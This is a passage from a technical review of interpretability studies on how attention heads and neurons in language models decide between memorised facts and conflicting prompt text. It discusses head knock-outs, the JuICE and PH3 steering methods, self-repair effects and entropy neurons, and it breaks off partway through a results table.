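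Suppose that every knock-out replaces a fifth of the model's prediction with a vague guess that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.10. On a clean prompt, the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.90 to 0.74. In a coherent conflict, it rises from 0.03 to 0.044. In substitution conflicts, the probability of the memorised answer falls if it started above 0.10 and rises if it started below. These rises and falls would match those that Li and colleagues found across layers, even if no component had a particular role.

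The floor also affects the results for single heads. In coherent conflicts, removing (8, 0) or (15, 6) lowered the memorised answer's probability by 0.03 or 0.04, to almost zero. A fall from 0.03 to 0.003 lowers the log-odds by about 2.3, nearly three times as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.80. The two heads that kept their roles may therefore support memory more strongly than the small changes in the table suggest.

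General damage is a poorer explanation for the reversal of (9, 3). Damage should lower the probability of likely answers and raise that of unlikely ones. Gemma gave the true capital for only 15.1% of the substitution prompts in the full dataset, so a loss of 0.08 is probably a large part of the memorised answer's probability. General damage would be unlikely to reduce an already unlikely answer that much while adding 0.13 to the competing answer. We can't rule out general damage without the starting probabilities, which the table omits.

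Another problem is that Li and colleagues picked the four heads with the most extreme effects in substitution conflicts. Heads picked this way will tend to have less extreme effects on other prompts. If removing a typical head helps the memorised answer in coherent conflicts, as removing almost any whole block does, we should expect some of the four to reverse, and the two that didn't would be more surprising than the two that did.

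A comparison with randomly chosen heads would help here. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of conflicts within a model's own memory, compares interventions on selected heads with interventions on the same number of random ones. For Gemma, the equivalent would be to knock out many random heads one at a time in both kinds of conflict and count how often their effects reverse.

Head (9, 3) might stand out in such a comparison. In another experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the heads whose removal most increased the memorised answer's probability in coherent conflicts. Removing the head with the largest effect raised it from 0.03 to 0.12, the same gain of 0.09 as removing (9, 3). So (9, 3) is probably among the most influential heads in coherent conflicts, and may even be that head.

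Measuring logits or log-probabilities would reduce the floor and ceiling problem, but their averages can move in the opposite direction to accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave Pythia models four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. In one setting, removing a set of heads reduced the right label's average lead in log-probability by 0.14 but increased accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. This can happen when small increases in the lead correct some answers while larger decreases leave other answers unchanged. It would therefore be best to report logits, probabilities and the share of answers that change.

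### Other reasons for a reversal

The coherent paragraph is longer than the single false sentence, repeats the false answer, puts more text between the first false statement and the question, and ends in a question-and-answer format. Any of these differences could change what a head does.

Fouilhé and colleagues inserted an unrelated passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8b, 128 tokens of it raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%, but in other model families such text often had the opposite effect. Coherent passages raised the probability of the prompt's answer in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19. A fair test of role switching should therefore include a third conflict prompt, with neutral text as long as the coherent paragraph, because if head (9, 3) also reversed on that prompt, coherence would not be the cause.

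A head's effect could also reverse because later layers use its output differently. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the scores of the memorised answer and the prompt's answer separate clearly only in the second half of a model's layers. They didn't test Gemma, but if it behaves similarly, heads (8, 0) and (9, 3) act before the scores separate and probably affect the answer mainly through later components.

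Suppose that (9, 3) only adds a vector to the last position that marks the subject as France. After one false sentence, later heads might use this vector mainly to recall "Paris". After a paragraph that repeatedly links France with Beijing, they might use it mainly to find "Beijing". Knocking out (9, 3) would then weaken the answer "Paris" in the first case and "Beijing" in the second, although the head did the same thing both times.

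Wang provides better evidence that heads can change roles. On one of the number tasks, a group of heads in Pythia-410M lowered the right label's score relative to the wrong one. When Wang tested such groups on a different family of number rules with the same prompt layout, they kept their roles. But on antonym prompts, the Pythia-410M group supported the right answer, and so did one of its heads when tested alone. On prompts about capitals, the group again worked against the right answer, while that head had little effect.

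For antonyms and capitals, Wang measured the right answer's logit, so the limits on probabilities can't explain the change. However, number rules and antonyms differ far more than two prompts about the capital of France do. Heads also kept their roles when only the rule family changed, not the layout, which is another reason to separate the effects of layout and coherence in Gemma.

### Evidence for stable roles

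PH3 offers some evidence that heads keep their roles. Jin and colleagues chose heads using one-sentence conflicts, and pruning those heads also steered models when the false claim came in a longer document. But these documents were a milder test than the coherent paragraph. Even before pruning, the models gave the memorised answer more often with documents than with single sentences, whereas Gemma almost never gave the true capital after a coherent paragraph.

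Li and colleagues applied PH3 to their own prompts, which was a harder test. When they used 200 examples to choose the heads, pruning raised Gemma's accuracy on capitals from 1.1% to 88.1% in coherent conflicts and from 15.1% to 64.3% in substitution conflicts. In coherent conflicts, it also raised accuracy from below 5% to between 87% and 93% in Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo and StableLM, but had no effect in Phi-2. General damage can't explain the gains, because a damaged model wouldn't name the right capital almost 90% of the time.

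PH3 normally selects heads using substitution conflicts. If Li and colleagues followed this procedure, the pruned heads as a group must have suppressed memorised answers in both kinds of conflict. This would be strong evidence that at least some heads have stable roles.

It is compatible with the reversals in the table. When PH3 restores memory, it prunes heads that work against the memorised answer. The four heads in the table supported the memorised answer in substitution conflicts, so there would have been no reason to prune them. The heads that copy from the prompt could be stable while some heads that help recall are not. A group of heads can also keep its overall effect even if a few of them reverse.

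The stability also held only for certain topics. With heads chosen using prompts about capitals, PH3 gave Gemma 82.7% accuracy on official languages in coherent conflicts, but 33.3% on athletes' sports and 0.0% on authors. A head could therefore have the same role in every prompt about capitals but a different role, or none, in prompts about books.

Li and colleagues' own steering method, JuICE, also relies on some heads having consistent effects across all three kinds of prompt. It excludes any head whose scaling helps the target answer on one kind of prompt and hurts it on another. In Gemma, they used five heads for each direction of scaling.

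### Why a reversal doesn't show two signals

Even if head (9, 3) reverses its role, it may support only one answer at a time. A head that always supports both answers can also look as if it switches between them.

Suppose a head adds four times its attention weight on "Beijing" to the logit of "Beijing", and four times its attention weight on "France" to the logit of "Paris". On one prompt, the attention weights are 0.5 and 0.3, so the head adds 2.0 to the "Beijing" logit and 1.2 to the "Paris" logit, a net effect of 0.8 in favour of "Beijing". On another prompt, the weights are 0.2 and 0.6, so it adds 0.8 and 2.4, a net effect of 1.6 in favour of "Paris". The head raises both logits on both prompts, and its QK and OV circuits are the same throughout.

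Unlike the previous head, a head that adds 0.8 points only to "Beijing" on the first prompt and 1.6 points only to "Paris" on the second does switch roles. Yet if nothing later in the model reacts, knocking out either of these two heads changes the logit difference by exactly the same amount.

Probabilities can be even more misleading. Suppose that on the first prompt the logit for "Beijing" is 1 point above the logit for "Paris", and no other token matters. "Paris" then has a probability of 27%. Removing the head that supports both answers cuts the lead to 0.2 points and raises the probability of "Paris" to 45%, even though the head had been adding 1.2 points to the logit for "Paris". So when Li and colleagues removed (9, 3), the 0.09 rise in the memorised answer's probability doesn't show that the head had been suppressing that answer.

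When other tokens have a lot of probability, removing a head that supports both answers can make both less likely. A drop in both would be better evidence of two signals, but none of the four heads in the table shows it. Their results could come from heads that switch role or from heads that carry both signals, so they don't show that any head carries both.

### Splitting a head's output by source

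To find two signals, we can examine what the head takes from each position in the prompt. If $u_y$ is the direction that raises the logit of token *y*, then head *h* takes from position *j* a direct contribution of

$$c_{h,j}(y) = A_{N,j}\,u_y^{\top}W_{OV}\,x_j$$

apart from the final rescaling. Adding these contributions over all positions gives the head's total score for *y*. In a conflict, we would do this for both "Paris" and "Beijing".

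Chughtai and colleagues used this method to identify the mixed heads described earlier. Across 106 factual prompts covering ten relations, they compared how much of each head's contribution to the right answer came from the subject and how much came from the words for the relation. They classed a head as a subject head or a relation head if that source contributed on average more than ten times as much as the other, and as mixed otherwise.

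One example is head 15 in layer 22 of Pythia-2.8b. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it raises the score of "basketball" using both the name and the words that follow. These are its contributions to the right sport for three athletes:

| Athlete | Sport | From the name | From "plays the sport of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
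| Mike Trout | baseball | 0.522 | 0.603 | 1.127 |
| Tom Brady | football | 0.893 | 0.561 | 1.456 |

The head therefore carries two useful signals in a single run, and their relative strength varies by athlete. Most of the support comes from the relation for Michael Jordan and from the name for Tom Brady. Describing only the larger signal would wrongly suggest that the head switches between two functions.

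Mixed heads are common and have a substantial effect. They made up 30% of the ten heads with the largest contributions on each prompt, and seven of the top ten for athletes' sports. They supplied 27% of the right answer's final logit, compared with 18% from subject heads, 24% from relation heads and 30% from MLPs. These shares exclude several components that suppressed the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues also removed the mixed heads' direct contributions to the output while leaving their effects on other components in place. This raised the model's loss by 91% for capitals and 346% for sports.

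The researchers acknowledge that the ten-to-one boundary is somewhat arbitrary. With a boundary of two to one, head 15 would no longer count as mixed on the Michael Jordan prompt, but it still would on the other two.

These results show that one head can carry two signals at once, but both contribute to recall. They would support CP superposition only if one signal came from memory and the other from a false statement in the prompt.

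Finding a head that raises the scores of both "Paris" and "Beijing" also wouldn't be enough. Relation heads raise the scores of many possible answers together, whatever the subject. For the prompt "England has the capital city of", the most important relation head promoted London, Paris and Delhi, among many other words. Such a head could raise both answers in the France conflict without copying anything from the false sentence. We would need to show that at least part of the support for "Beijing" comes from that word in the prompt.

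Other results from the same study suggest that heads keep stable roles. Subject heads often promote the same facts about a person or place regardless of the question. Some still promote "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Certain heads attend to the subject more when the question is about the type of fact they promote, but Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of clear cases. So the changes in attention that make the invented head reverse may be uncommon, at least in short prompts with no conflict.

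### Position and origin

A head can take information from a different position than the one where it originated. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that promoted the athlete's correct sport while attending only to the relation. When they stopped the relation tokens from attending to the athlete's name, the head promoted the same set of sports for every athlete. An earlier head must therefore have moved information about the athlete to the relation tokens.

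A knowledge conflict makes this problem worse because the second "France" in the substitution prompt may already contain information about "Beijing". The first "France" is a safer source. Researchers could also block attention from the second "France" to "Beijing" and see which contributions disappear.

The vector at the "Beijing" position may also contain information about France from earlier in the sentence, including the memorised answer. If a head uses this position to raise the score of "Paris", it may be retrieving a fact that an earlier component moved there; it isn't copying "Beijing". To test for copying, we could replace "Beijing" with "Tokyo" and check whether the head raises the score of "Tokyo" by about as much as it raised the score of "Beijing".

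### Evidence from prompts with conflicts

Studies of conflicting instructions have used similar methods. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) compares how much two sets of tokens contribute through attention to the model's top next token. It adds up these contributions over all heads, so heads that each specialise in one of two opposing signals could give the same totals as heads that carry both. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives a formula that groups each head's contributions separately by part of the prompt. Applying this formula to both answers in a factual conflict would come close to the test needed to resolve the dispute.

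Wang also splits heads' outputs by source position. The results show that attention weights alone aren't enough to measure a position's effect on the answer, which can be large even when the position doesn't receive much attention. Heads that opposed the right label attended less to the example labels than heads that supported it. Yet in one of the opposing heads, almost all of the negative contribution came from the example labels. When Wang kept the attention weights fixed but shuffled the value vectors, this contribution shrank by 82% on one task and 52% on the other.

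The closest evidence for factual conflicts comes from Ortu and colleagues, who found that the influential heads attend mainly to the false answer, whether they favour the true or the false answer. Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed this in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) adds that the two suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, give the false answer the lowest scores of any heads in GPT-2 small, and that their scores for the true answer are below the average for their layers.

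This looks more like separate heads for copying and suppression than heads that carry two answers. But Wang's results show that we shouldn't infer a head's contributions from its attention alone. GPT-2 small also rarely answered from memory on these prompts, so a model that recalls facts more reliably might have different kinds of heads.

### What a decisive test would look like

A good test would split the output of each influential head by source position, for both answers, in substitution and coherent conflicts. The main possibilities would give different results:

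| Account | Within one conflict prompt | When a paragraph replaces the single false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | The head supports one answer | It supports the same answer |
| Switching alone | The head supports one answer | It supports the other answer |
| Two signals with stable strengths | The head copies "Beijing" from the prompt and retrieves "Paris" from "France" | Both signals remain, and the same one is stronger |
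| Two signals with changing strengths | The head copies "Beijing" from the prompt and retrieves "Paris" from "France" | Both signals remain, but the other one becomes stronger |

Heads that suppress an answer need separate treatment, because a head that contributes a negative score for "Beijing" can favour "Paris" without retrieving it. The results should also show the strength of each signal instead of relying on a fixed boundary, since a head with signals of 2.0 and 0.2 is very different from one with 2.0 and 1.8.

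If a head appears to carry two signals, researchers could remove them one at a time. Deleting only the contribution from "Beijing" should lower the score for "Beijing" and leave the head's direct support for "Paris" unchanged. If they instead block attention to "Beijing" before the softmax, the other attention weights rise so that they still sum to one, and the head may retrieve "Paris" more strongly. Deleting the contribution after the softmax avoids this.

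The method would still miss heads that affect the answer only through later layers, which may include (9, 3). Researchers would need path patching to find which later heads use the output of these heads, and would then need to split the later heads' outputs by source. If the output of (9, 3) stayed the same in both kinds of conflict while its effect on later heads changed, the reversal would come from the rest of the circuit. If its output carried different information in each kind of conflict, the head itself would be switching roles.

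## Whether changes to several heads add up

PH3 and similar methods score heads one at a time but then change many of them at once. This works best if the effects add up. For example, if knocking out one head raises the logit of "Paris" by 1 and knocking out another raises it by 2, knocking out both should raise it by 3. Li and colleagues found that the effects of knock-outs in Gemma don't always add up, though we might expect them to if heads had fixed, separate roles.

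### Three knock-outs and ten

They used coherent conflicts about capitals that Gemma knew. On a small part of the dataset, they knocked out heads one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal raised the probability of the memorised capital. They then knocked out the highest-ranked heads together on the remaining prompts:

| Heads knocked out | Average probability of the memorised answer |
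|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

Removing the first three heads adds 0.21. Removing each of the next seven should add a little more, but removing them as well takes away almost half of the 0.21. Li and colleagues' explanation is that removing earlier heads changes the vector a later head receives, so a head that used to work against the memorised answer may now support it. This result and the role reversals are their experimental evidence for CP superposition.

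Whether the first three effects add up depends on the scale. The second and third heads helped less than the first when Li and colleagues ranked them, so adding probabilities gives at most about 0.30, not far above 0.24. The shortfall could be much larger in logits. The first removal raises the log-odds of the memorised answer by about 1.5 (treating the average as if it were one prompt), and three removals of that size would bring its probability to about 0.73. Li and colleagues don't report the other heads' individual effects, so we can't tell how large the shortfall is. The drop from three heads to ten is more informative, because adding seven helpful effects should not lower the total on any scale.

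The drop could have simpler causes. Some heads chosen on a small sample, especially those lower down the list, may have been selected by chance and may not help on other prompts. Removing ten heads may also damage the model enough to shift probability to irrelevant words. The probability of the prompt's answer, "Beijing", would help distinguish general damage, which should lower it too, from a recovery of copying, which should raise it. The result also comes from a single model and a single topic.

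PH3's results are a reason not to generalise from this table. PH3 also knocks out a group of heads together, and on Gemma it brought accuracy on capitals in coherent conflicts to 88.1%. So the effects of knocking out many heads can combine well in the same model on the same kind of prompt. The results may differ because the two experiments choose heads differently. PH3 scores each head while holding the others fixed, which favours heads that act directly on the answer. Li and colleagues ranked heads by their total effect, including any changes they cause in later layers, and those changes may be different once other heads are missing.

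### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed their steering method, JuICE (Just Run Twice), to avoid this problem. It first selects heads, then runs the model twice on each prompt.

To steer a model towards memory, they used four facts about capitals to select heads, writing each fact as a clean prompt, a substitution conflict and a coherent conflict. They scaled each head's output by several factors and added up the changes in the probability of the memorised answer. They kept separate totals for positive and negative factors, because strengthening some heads helps memory, as does weakening or reversing others.

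A head stays on a list only if its total isn't negative for any of the three kinds of prompt. JuICE then ranks the remaining heads by the sum of their three totals and keeps the top five on each list for the smaller models (Gemma, Phi-2 and StableLM) and the top ten for the larger ones (Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo). The selection depends heavily on this ranking because the first filter is fairly loose: a head with random effects would pass it about one time in eight. Still, JuICE worked well on Gemma with one to ten facts in the selection set.

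In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally while JuICE saves the outputs of the selected heads. In the second run, JuICE adds a multiple β of each saved output to whatever the head now produces. Li and colleagues compare this with a variant called JuNE (Just Run Once), which uses the same heads but scales their current outputs in a single run:

$$\text{JuICE: } h_{\text{now}} + \beta\,h_{\text{saved}} \qquad\qquad \text{JuNE: } h_{\text{now}} + \beta\,h_{\text{now}}$$

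They choose β on a validation set, from 0 to 5 for heads to strengthen and from −3 to 0 for heads to weaken or reverse. With β = −1, JuNE is an ordinary knock-out.

Suppose a head normally adds 2 points to "Beijing", but after changes to earlier heads it adds 1 point to "Paris" instead. With β = −1, JuNE deletes the head's current output, so "Paris" loses that point. JuICE subtracts the saved output, which lowers "Beijing" by 2 points and leaves the point for "Paris".

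Heads in the earliest layer that the method changes receive the same input in both runs, so JuICE and JuNE do the same thing to them for a given β. The two differ only when changing one head alters the output of a selected head in a later layer. The gap between their results therefore roughly measures how much these later changes matter.

### The two-layer proof

Li and colleagues also use their hand-built transformer to offer a proof that running twice is better. Its layer-one head marks each token with the one before it, and its layer-two head copies and recalls. With the earlier values (*T* = 20, $C_1$ = 4, $C_2$ = 2 and $C_3$ = $C_4$ = 10), the prompt's answer has a logit of 6.83 and the memorised answer has a logit of 0.92 when the two conflict.

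The proof compares two ways of deleting both heads. If we set both outputs to zero in a single run, neither answer gets any support, so the model can only guess.

JuICE with β = −1 gives a different result. In the second run, subtracting the layer-one head's saved output removes the marks. The layer-two head then has nothing to match for copying, so it gives the subject 28% of its attention and every other position about 4%. Its output now gives the memorised answer 2.80 and the prompt's answer 0.38. Subtracting its saved output from the first run leaves

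$$\text{memory: } 2.80 - 0.92 = 1.88 \qquad \text{context: } 0.38 - 6.83 = -6.45$$

The other fillers in the prompt end up at about 0.25, so the memorised answer wins.

This advantage depends on deleting both heads. Deleting only the layer-one head in a single run gives the memorised answer 2.80 and the prompt's answer 0.38, so the model already answers from memory.

JuNE's selection rule should pick the layer-one head for deletion. On a clean recall prompt, all the support for the right answer comes from the layer-two head, so deleting that head would fail the clean-prompt check. Deleting the layer-one head makes no difference on such a prompt, so it passes. PH3 should also prune the layer-one head first, because it starts with the lowest memory scores. If we apply that score to the logits, the layer-one head scores about 0 and the layer-two head about +1.5. The proof shows that deleting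 the wrong heads together can fail, but not that JuNE or PH3 would delete those heads in this model.

### Results on six models

The experiments are better evidence for the second run. Li and colleagues selected heads using only capitals, then tested six models on all six sets of facts. These are average percentages of true answers in coherent conflicts, with PH3 using its usual 200 examples to choose heads:

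| Model | Unmodified | PH3 | JuNE | JuICE | Gain from the second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.2 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 73.4 | 20.7 |
| Llama 2 | 0.2 | 54.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 | 0.4 | 39.2 | 73.7 | 84.7 | 11.0 |
| OLMo | 1.8 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 66.5 | 3.1 |
| Phi-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 50.2 | 6.5 |
| StableLM | 0.0 | 43.2 | 51.6 | 63.5 | 11.9 |

JuICE had the highest average in every model. It also did little harm to ordinary recall. On clean prompts, Gemma's accuracy was 79.1% with JuICE and 78.1% without any intervention, but only 61.2% with PH3. Most of PH3's loss came from authors, where accuracy fell from 73.0% to 33.3%, and from companies.

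JuNE is a fairer comparison than PH3 for measuring the effect of JuICE's second run, because JuNE and JuICE use the same selection stage. PH3 normally selects heads on substitution conflicts and only removes them, while JuICE tests heads on all three kinds of prompt and can strengthen heads as well as weaken them. Compared with JuNE, the second run added 3 to 21 points in coherent conflicts and 4 to 16 points in substitution conflicts.

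The results vary widely between topics. More than half of Gemma's average gain of 20.7 points comes from authors, where accuracy rose from 2.9% to 68.0%. On official languages, it rose only from 84.0% to 85.2%. In OLMo, running twice gave lower accuracy than running once on headquarters (56.4% compared with 61.6%) and official languages (87.0% compared with 92.6%).

PH3 did about as well as JuICE on substitution conflicts in some models. In Llama 2, PH3 reached 82.0%, JuICE 82.5% and JuNE 74.4%. In OLMo, PH3 reached 78.4% and JuICE 77.5%. PH3 should not have done so well if knock-outs generally counteracted one another.

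When Li and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompts, keeping the intervention the same, JuICE's average in coherent conflicts fell from 73.4% to 70.5% in Gemma but from 84.7% to 70.7% in Llama 3. JuICE still had a large effect, since the unmodified models stayed below 3% on these prompts.

The method can also steer models towards the prompt. Li and colleagues tested this on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages that contradict what the model has memorised, and on four tasks from MemoTrap. One of these asks the model to end a well-known proverb with the wrong word, such as "early" after "Better late than". JuICE had the highest average across the five tasks in all six models. But much of the gain from the second run came from the proverb task, which the researchers had used to select the heads. In Gemma, accuracy on that task rose from 26.8% with JuNE to 74.6% with JuICE.

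On NQ-Swap, a simpler method called context-aware decoding beat JuICE in three of the six models. It compares the model's predictions with and without the context and amplifies the difference:

| Model | Context-aware decoding | JuICE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 | 29.8 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo | 41.0 | 27.4 |
| Phi-2 | 41.1 | 30.1 |
| StableLM | 37.0 | 13.0 |

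OLMo's average for context-aware decoding may be unreliable. Its published results with this method on the other four tasks are identical to those for a plain instruction, which looks like a copying error.

### Cost and limits

Li and colleagues say that saving the first run's outputs may slightly slow the model and use more memory. Running the model twice should roughly double the computation for each prediction. They present JuICE mainly as a way to test their account of knowledge conflicts, and say it may not suit applications where efficiency matters most.

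JuICE also needs labelled data beyond the four examples used to select heads, because Li and colleagues set the scaling factors on a separate validation set. It doesn't determine whether the context or the model's memory is right, so the user has to choose which to favour. The tests of restoring memorised answers use entirely false contexts, while real documents are often partly relevant, and the memorised and contextual answers may not always be clearly different.

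All the JuICE results above come from its developers' own experiments. Other researchers can repeat the tests because the code is public and the project page, *Taming Knowledge Conflict in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025), gives the name of the benchmark of clean and conflicting prompts, ParaConflict. Repeating the comparison between knocking out three heads and knocking out ten would be especially useful on other models, with groups of randomly chosen heads as controls.

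### Self-repair

Self-repair may also explain why knock-outs don't add up. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output from other prompts. They measured how much each later layer directly added to the logit of the model's top answer.

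"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" found that removing an attention layer that supported the answer often caused a later attention layer to support it more. The paper calls this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the removal.

In the middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If removing a layer directly lowered the answer's logit by 1.0, the final drop would be only about 0.3. Wang and colleagues had suspected that models learn to compensate in this way because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. But this model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

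McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, and their prompts contained no conflicts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, which was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, later components added back more than the head had contributed, so removing a helpful head made the right token more likely.

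Part of the self-repair doesn't involve other heads or MLPs at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number *S* that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′ and everything that remains counts for more. If the head acts only on the final vector, the change in the right token's logit is

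$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

where Δ*d* is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose that the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by only 0.21, because a 2% change in scale has restored more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

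They also found that setting a head's output to zero can change the scale strongly. For one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, this sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had supported that token. Li and colleagues also set heads to zero, so rescaling probably affects their results somewhat. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which increases any existing lead. In most coherent conflicts, that would favour "Beijing".

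### Heads that react without changing role

L10H7 and L11H10, the two heads that suppress copying in GPT-2 small, are an example of heads that interact while keeping the same role. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, L10H7 lowers the logit of another "love", which makes "war" more likely. When a test in *Copy Suppression* removed everything L10H7 does except suppress copying, 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text remained. Up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the model's loss passes through L11H10.

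On the task with two names, the researchers removed the three heads that normally copy the right name. L10H7 and L11H10 then had less copying to suppress, so they lowered that name's logit less, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Much of the rest came from the backup heads that Wang and colleagues had seen take over the copying. These heads attend to a name more when earlier heads aren't already copying it.

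The same reactions could reduce the effect of knocking out a head in a knowledge conflict. If we remove a head that copies "Beijing", the suppressing heads suppress "Beijing" less, and backup heads may start to copy it.

Li and colleagues compare their result to the Hydra effect, although they credit that effect to *Copy Suppression* instead of McGrath and colleagues. Both explanations involve later components that react to a changed input, but they differ in whether a head that reacts has taken on a new role or is doing its usual job more or less strongly.

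Such reactions also occur in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Gemma, Llama 3 and OLMo, each layer tended to partly reverse the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers was about −0.2, while the outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. The pattern was absent early in OLMo's training and grew stronger later. Their interventions also showed that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction according to the previous layer's output.

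This kind of correction doesn't seem to explain which models benefit from JuICE's second run. OLMo has the pattern but gained the least. The Phi family doesn't have it, yet Phi-2 gained more than OLMo, although Patrawala and colleagues may not have tested Phi-2 itself.

Self-repair also doesn't easily explain why ten knock-outs did worse than three. Suppose later layers always restore 70% of whatever a knock-out removes. Three knock-outs that would directly change a logit by 1, 2 and 3 points would then have net effects of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and a combined effect of 1.8. The effects are smaller but still add up. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation was roughly proportional in this way across prompts, though they didn't remove several layers at once.

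Knocking out extra heads can do harm only if the remaining heads overcorrect. For example, a backup head might start copying "Beijing" only when several other copying heads are missing, and then copy it more strongly than the last head removed did. Rushing and Nanda found this kind of overcorrection on individual tokens, but not on average. Ordinary self-repair can therefore explain diminishing returns more easily than a fall from 0.24 to 0.14.

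### What non-additive effects say about sharing

The effects of removing several heads can add up even when each head carries both contextual and memorised knowledge. Suppose that ten heads each add 1 point to the logit of "Beijing" and 0.5 to that of "Paris", and nothing later in the model reacts to their removal. Removing any one of them reduces the lead of "Beijing" by 0.5 points, and removing all ten reduces it by 5. Apart from the final rescaling, the effects on the logits can fail to add up only if a later component reacts.

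Separate heads can also fail the test. The table below compares two versions of the two-layer example, one with a shared layer-two head for copying and recall, and one with a separate head for each. The layer-one head marks tokens in both versions. "Copying head" refers to the shared head in the first version and the separate copying head in the second.

| Removed | Shared: prompt's answer | Shared: memorised answer | Separate: prompt's answer | Separate: memorised answer |
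|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.83 | 0.92 | 7.42 | 2.80 |
| Marking head | 0.38 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 2.80 |
| Copying head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.80 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.80 |

When separate heads do the marking and copying, removing the marking head improves the memorised answer's position relative to the prompt's answer by 6.9 points, and removing the copying head improves it by 7.4. Removing both improves it by only 7.4, rather than the sum of 14.3, because the marking head affects the answer only through the copying head. The heads in any induction circuit should interact like this, whatever other roles they have.

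The shared version matches the Gemma result better in one respect. Once the marking head is gone, removing the shared head as well eliminates the memorised answer's 2.4-point lead, whereas the second removal in the separate version slightly increases the lead. The drop from three heads to ten is therefore somewhat easier to explain if some heads are shared.

But a drop can also occur when copying and recall take place in separate heads. Suppose that an early head passes on information about France, which a copying head uses to find "Beijing" and a recall head uses to retrieve "Paris". Removing the early head lowers the score of "Beijing" by 3 points and that of "Paris" by 1, so "Paris" gains 2 points relative to "Beijing". If we have already removed the copying head, removing the early head only lowers the score of "Paris" by 1 point and doesn't affect "Beijing". The early head's output is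 the same in both cases. It contributes indirectly to both answers, as CP superposition requires on a loose reading, but it contains neither of them.

JuICE's success is ambiguous in the same way. Its saved outputs don't change when other heads react, so it should help whether those heads switch roles, compensate for each other or merely lose their usual input. The gap between JuNE and JuICE is good evidence that these reactions matter in most of the six models, but it isn't evidence that the same heads carry both answers.

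The memorised answer's own logit would be a better test than additivity. In the table, removing the marking head raises this logit from 0.92 to 2.80 in the shared version, because attention moves from the prompt's answer to the subject, but leaves it at 2.80 in the separate version. Researchers could disable the heads that feed a copying head in Gemma and measure how much support for "Paris" that head then takes from the first "France" in the prompt. If this support rises as the head stops copying "Beijing", the two operations compete for attention inside one head. If the extra support comes from other heads, the cause is more likely a reaction between separate heads.

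## Whether attention heads settle which answer wins

All three accounts assume that attention largely decides between the memorised answer and the one in the prompt. Jin and colleagues found some support for this, since attention outputs match the final answer far more often than MLP outputs do. But a component can affect the answer without containing it. If the early MLPs don't add "Paris" to the vector at "France", a head that relies on them has nothing to retrieve, even though the head works as usual.

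### Entropy neurons

Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to how active it is. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied a rare kind called entropy neurons, which make the model's probabilities more or less spread out but barely change the order of the candidate tokens. Earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues had suggested that induction heads influence these neurons, so it seemed possible that the neurons regulate copying.

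The researchers looked for entropy neurons in the last layer, using two measures. With $w$ as the vector that a neuron adds and $u_t$ as the direction that raises the logit of token *t*, these are

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left[\frac{u_t \cdot w}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right] \qquad \rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^\top w\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $V_0$ contains the directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. Entropy neurons have a low LogitVar and a high ρ, which means that they do little to raise one token's logit above another's. Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, had 12 of them among the last layer's 8,192 neurons.

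Tighidet and colleagues gave five models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They fixed the entropy neurons at their average activity and counted how often the source of the answer changed. They also did this with 100 random groups of the same number of neurons, whose average results are in brackets. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Prompts where the source changed | Memorised answers that became the prompt's | Answers from neither source that became the prompt's |
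|---|---|---|---|
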